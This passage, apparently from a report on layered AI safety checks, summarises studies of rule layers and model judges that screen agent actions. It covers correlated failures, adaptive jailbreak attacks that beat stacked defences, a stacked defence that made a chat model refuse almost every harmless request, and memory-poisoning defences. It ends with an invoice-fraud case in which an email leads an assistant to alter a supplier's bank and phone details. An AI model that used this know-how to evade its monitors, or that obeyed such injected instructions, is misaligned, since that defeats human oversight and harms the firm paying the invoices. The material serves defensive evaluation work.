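
Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured these correlations for checks on agents' actions. The October 2026 study used 1,119 labelled actions, mostly commands and code. Of these, 560 should be blocked, 379 should be allowed, and 180 should only trigger a warning. Yang left the warning cases out of the error rates.

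The rule layer searches an action's text for 174 patterns. The four model judges, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), read the proposed action and allow it, issue a warning, block it or refer it to a person.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and the Opus judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of harmful actions would get past both. In the test, 7 of the 560 harmful actions (1.3%) did.

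The Haiku judge also missed 10.5% of harmful actions. If Haiku's and Opus's misses were independent, both judges would miss 1.1% of harmful actions, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions). The correlation between their misses is about 0.43, compared with −0.02 for the rule layer and Opus. Adding Haiku to Opus halved the misses, whereas adding the rule layer to Opus cut them by almost nine-tenths.

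Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers, n. For two layers:

```
n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),   where g = √(p₁p₂)
```

Here g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates. The formula gives the number of independent layers, each missing at rate g, that would produce the joint miss rate in the test. The two pairs give:

```
rule layer and Opus:   g = √(0.1339 × 0.1054) = 0.1188
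                       n = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.1188 = 2.06

Haiku and Opus:        g = 0.1054
                       n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 = 1.32
```

The rule layer and the judge were therefore equivalent to about two independent layers (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.48), and the two judges to about one and a third (1.16 to 1.49). The first figure is slightly above 2 because the rule layer and the judge both missed the same action less often than would be expected if their misses were independent, which may be chance.

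The lowest possible n is 1 when the two layers have equal miss rates, and higher when the rates differ. A high n can therefore partly reflect a mismatch between a good layer and a poor one, so Yang reports the lowest possible n for each pair.

Other pairs followed the same pattern. The rule layer paired with any one judge was equivalent to between 1.80 and 2.13 layers, while any two judges together were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57. Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and pairing it with each of the other four judges was equivalent to between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

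These results don't establish that rules and judges are independent. None of the rule-and-judge pairs passed the statistical test for independence that Yang had set in advance, mostly because both layers missed too few of the same harmful actions. Yang also developed the rule layer, and 473 of the 560 harmful actions came from collections that had been used to tune or patch its rules.

The rule layer missed 52.9% on the third collection, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules weren't written for. Even if a layer like that fails independently of a judge, it still lets through about half of what the judge misses.

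Yang also ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky code snippets that another team had collected. Every layer missed most of them. The rule layer's misses still overlapped less with each judge's than the judges' misses did with one another, but they were far from independent. On a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (independence), the rule-and-judge pairs scored between 0.43 and 0.49, and the judge pairs scored between 0.11 and 0.19.

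### Why do judges miss the same actions?

Two layers can fail together without copying each other or sharing a design flaw. Suppose 80% of harmful actions are easy and no judge ever misses them. The other 20% are hard, and each judge misses half of these, independently of the other judge. Each judge then misses 10% overall, so multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 1%. The real rate is:

```
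0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05
```

That is 5%, close to the figure for Haiku and Opus, although the imaginary judges have nothing in common except the cases they face.

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago, when they tried to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. Yang cites Eckhardt and Lee, who showed in 1985 that having some cases harder than others is enough to make independently written programs fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found experimentally that such programs do not fail independently.

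Difficulty explains an estimated 31.8% to 61.8% of the overlap between Yang's judges, depending on which other layers Yang used to measure difficulty and how the study counted referrals to a person. Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, tended to fool two judges at once. If anything, the judges missed these together less often than plain commands, but the comparison included very few cases.

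### A better rule set that added nothing

Yang's results show that comparing how many harmful actions each candidate misses by itself can be a very poor way to choose a new layer. The study started with three judges, added one more layer, and counted the harmful actions that only the new layer caught. The table adds up the results for all four possible groups of three judges, so the same action can count more than once. It counts a referral to a person as a miss.

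| Layer added to three judges | Harmful actions missed alone | Harmful actions newly caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added no protection to the stack, because the judges would have stopped every additional action the rules caught. The simple list missed almost everything, but it caught a few actions that three judges had let through.

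The comparison covers only one set of extra rules, and Yang warns against concluding that better rules are always redundant. They would also matter more to a firm that used no judges, or whose judges were often unavailable. Still, the comparison shows that you can't tell from a layer's miss rate how much it will add to the layers already in place.

### Does a referral count as a catch?

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person, far more than any other layer. If a referral counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% and was easily the best judge. If it counts as a miss, the figure is 9.8%. The choice also changes which stack looks best:

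| Stack | Missed by every layer, if referrals count as caught | If referrals count as missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 35 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 7 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2 |

Four judges do slightly better than the rule layer and Opus under the first method, but let through almost three times as many harmful actions under the second. Yang found five conclusions that changed this way, always in favour of the judge that referred most often. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that the other three judges all missed, but eight of those were only referrals.

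Whether referrals should count as catches depends on how the person receiving them handles them. Counting them as catches is reasonable if an employee investigates each one properly, but they are closer to misses if the employee approves almost everything. Yang's test had no human reviewers, so it can't show which way of counting is right.

Referrals can also make a stack look less disruptive than it is. In Patil's simulation, flagging doubtful messages instead of blocking them reduced the reported false-alarm rate from 13.8% to 2.9%. The flagged messages still need some kind of follow-up, which that rate doesn't include.

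Judges may also change without the firm knowing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each response. Versions can differ greatly. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and wrongly flagged 4 harmless ones, while Sonnet 4.6, in a later run, missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The difference between rule-and-judge pairs and judge pairs remained despite these changes, but a firm that measured its false alarms with one version could get a very different number with the next version.

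### What happens when the attacker can choose?

Yang fixed the test actions in advance, so the joint miss rates are averages over a list that attackers don't have to follow. An attacker who finds a way to write a command that matches none of the 174 patterns can reuse it every time. The rule layer misses all of these attacks, so only the judge can stop them, and the attacker can reword the command to mislead the judge as well.

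The seven actions that got past both the rule layer and Opus show the same problem. They are 1.3% of the list, but an attacker who finds one may be able to repeat it. Yang therefore warns against relying on two equivalent layers to stop someone who is looking for actions that both miss. This warning seems necessary, because the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues defeated defences with near-zero published attack success rates.

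Yang didn't test rules like the verified list of suppliers' accounts, which an attacker can't bypass by rewording. The results may therefore understate how much a well-chosen rule layer helps under attack.

### Seven defences against an adaptive attacker

A study from August 2026 did use an attacker who adapted. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, put seven jailbreak defences around Vicuna-7B, a small open model:

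- two filters that look for statistically unusual text;
- two probes that look for signs of a harmful request in the model's internal activity;
- a guard model that classifies requests and responses;
- an added prompt that encourages the model to refuse;
- a method that alters the request in several ways, gets a response to each version and follows the majority.

The attacking program combined sentences that framed a harmful request, kept the most promising combinations and revised them to get past the defence. The researchers ran it three times on 100 harmful requests. With no added defence, it succeeded 74% of the time. Six of the seven defences left its success rate between 65% and 75%. The seventh, the guard model, reduced it to 3%.

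All seven together reduced the rate to 2.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the guard model alone. The researchers therefore also attacked the other six as a stack:

| Six defences without the guard model | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Best single defence | 65% |
| Multiplying the six separate rates | 14% |
| Requests on which all six failed when attacked separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |

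Multiplying the defences' separate rates gives an answer that is far too low. The model itself resisted the attack on 26% of requests, and each defence's rate already includes this resistance, so multiplying the rates counts it six times.

The 47% estimate avoids that mistake by counting only the requests that broke every defence, but it was still 10 percentage points too low. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the defences, which separate tests can't detect. They also attacked four pairs of defences, and the separate tests underestimated the attacks' success rate for all four. No pair did better than its stronger defence alone.

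In the first version of the study, the researchers reported correlations between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen pairs of defences they could measure, and took this as strong evidence that the defences shared failures. For the revision, they also compared repeated runs of the attack on the model with no added defence. These runs had an average correlation of 0.62 because some requests were easier to exploit than others. Correlations for the pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so none of these pairs was clearly more correlated than two attacks on an unprotected model.

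The correlations reveal little about which defences share a weakness, so they don't show that the defences were independent. When the researchers tested all seven on the same 800 attack prompts, two had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any prompts, so both gave the same results as no defence at all.

The guard model's success also depended on the attack. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote the requests, got past the guard 19% of the time, despite far fewer attempts. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no defence, so the guard made little difference. Tests of the first attack alone would have suggested that the guard stopped nearly everything.

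Not all of this applies to agents. The study covers single messages to two small, older chat models, and its attackers wanted the models to write harmful text, not make a payment. The percentages could be very different for a current agent. In addition, most of the defences examined the wording of the request or depended on the protected model's response, whereas a check on an agent's actions can compare an account number with a record that the model never accesses.

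The testing method carries over better. A firm should test the assembled stack against more than one kind of attack and include a run with no defence for comparison. If it also records which layer stopped each attack, as Han did, it can tell which layers contribute anything.

### False alarms across a whole task

A stack lets a harmful action through only if every layer misses it, but it interrupts a harmless action if any layer raises an alarm. Suppose each of k independent layers flags a share f of harmless actions. For a task with m harmless actions:

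```
share of actions flagged    = 1 − (1 − f)^k
share of tasks interrupted  = 1 − (1 − f)^(k × m)
```

These are the results for layers with a 2% false-alarm rate and tasks of 20 actions:

| Layers | Harmless actions flagged | Harmless tasks interrupted at least once |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.0% | 33% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 55% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 87% |

With five layers, the office assistant would finish only about one harmless task in eight without interruption. For no more than 5% of these tasks to be interrupted, each layer could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 2,000 (0.05%). Kolluri and colleagues don't count an interrupted task as completed without help. Because attacks are rare, almost all the interruptions would be false alarms.

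Correlation between the layers' false alarms reduces the total number the stack raises. If all five layers flagged the same harmless actions, the stack would still flag only 2% of actions. Ideally, then, the layers would miss different harmful actions but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones.

A layer that adds protection may also add false alarms. In Yang's test, the rule layer added the most protection, but it also wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions. Each of the four main judges shared at most one of those false alarms, so nearly all of them were new.

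Combining layers can also create false alarms that no layer produces alone. Alotaibi and colleagues sent 100 harmless requests to Vicuna-7B, which refused 8 with no added defence. When they tested the seven defences separately, the model refused 60 of the requests under at least one defence. With all seven combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had answered under every individual defence. The added prompt and the altered copies change the model's response before the probes examine it. On a larger set of harmless requests, the model refused 398 of 400 with the full stack.

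The stack that protected this model best also made the assistant almost useless, so it would have been the first one a firm switched off. A developer who added up separate test results would have expected many refusals, but not such a severe loss of usefulness.

### What four memory defences cost

The costs were much lower in *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, September 2026), which tested four defences for agents with lasting memory on conversations that contained no attacks. Sanitisation looks for suspicious wording before the agent saves a memory. Provenance records the source of each memory. Anomaly detection uses a language model to examine each message before the agent saves anything from it. Reranking uses a language model to assess each memory when the agent retrieves it and remove any it classes as untrustworthy.

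The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, and Bhowmik repeated every test three times. The accuracy figures cover only the 200 questions that had an answer in the conversation.

| Defence | Harmless material held back | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sanitisation | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.8 points | 0% |
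| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Reranking | 169 of 7,650 retrieved memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

No defence measurably reduced accuracy, alone or in the stack, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The defences probably did not cause the apparent gain of 4.7 points by improving the agent's answers. Blocking one message changes the memories the agent saves afterwards, and accuracy for a single conversation could vary by up to 9 points even when the defences blocked nothing.

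An earlier version of the study reported that reranking reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the agent with reranking had been using a different language model from the agent without it. The difference in models accounted for about two-thirds of the apparent loss.

The accuracy figures also do not capture some of the harm. Reranking alone removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A reviewer and Bhowmik examined 50 of the removals and found only two justified. Another 26 removed something relevant to the question, but the answer changed from right to wrong in only three of those. An assistant might therefore perform well on a test while regularly working without information it should have had.

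These defences were simple, and two of them had nothing to act on in these conversations. The messages carried no information about their origin, so the provenance check couldn't have blocked any of them. A stricter check on a busy office's email would probably hold back more messages. Not every protection adds so few tokens, as the FIDES-based planner for computer use showed.

### Faults and delays from combining layers

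Bhowmik's stack failed the first time it ran. Each defence was a layer of software around the next, but the reranker was written to access the memory store directly. It worked alone but raised an error on every question when stacked. Bhowmik fixed the fault before collecting the published results.

A silent error can be worse than an obvious one like this, which is inconvenient but safe. Bhowmik's earlier code treated a check as passed if the call to the language model kept failing, so a defence could stop working while the agent carried on normally. The firm should test what each layer does when another is missing, slow or broken. If a check on a payment returns no verdict, the system should refuse the payment.

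Bhowmik measured tokens instead of delay because waits imposed by the model provider would have distorted the timings. Delays measured for single layers give a rough idea of what a stack might add. Advani measured roughly 0.6 seconds per check for model judges. At that speed, three judges running one after another would add 36 seconds to a 20-action task, or about 12 seconds if they ran at the same time.

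Running judges at the same time reduces delay but not token use. A firm could run the rule layer first and skip the judges when a rule blocks the action, but this saves little on ordinary work, because harmless actions should pass the rules and still need every judge. Patil's target is less than half a second of added delay for all layers together, and even one of the judges Advani timed would exceed that.

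If an employee needs five minutes to review each alert, one false alarm delays the task far more than all the automatic checks combined, so reducing false alarms may save more time than speeding up the checks.

### Choose a layer for what the others miss

Before adding a layer, the firm should collect the harmful and harmless actions that its present stack lets through. It can then run each candidate layer on both sets. A useful candidate catches many of the harmful actions and flags few of the harmless ones. Its miss rate on all harmful actions matters much less, because the existing layers already stop most of them. Once the firm has chosen a layer, it should attack the new stack as a whole, since the layers may interact.

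Yang's results favour combining a rule layer with a judge over combining two judges. But every layer in that study examined the action's text, so the results don't show how much a firm gains from adding a layer that uses different information. The invoice fraud suggests this gain could be large.

If the criminal's account number is already in the supplier's record, a second or third judge that reads the record will probably approve the payment, whichever company made it. Phoning the supplier can still reveal the fraud, because the supplier's answer doesn't depend on that record.

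If 30 suppliers change banks in a year and an employee calls before the first payment to each changed account, the employee makes 30 calls. Another judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would stop about 200 of the firm's 10,000 honest payments a year and might still approve the fraud.

The telephone number also has to come from somewhere the assistant can't edit. If the criminal's email got the assistant to change both the account and the telephone number in the supplier's record, the employee would call the criminal.
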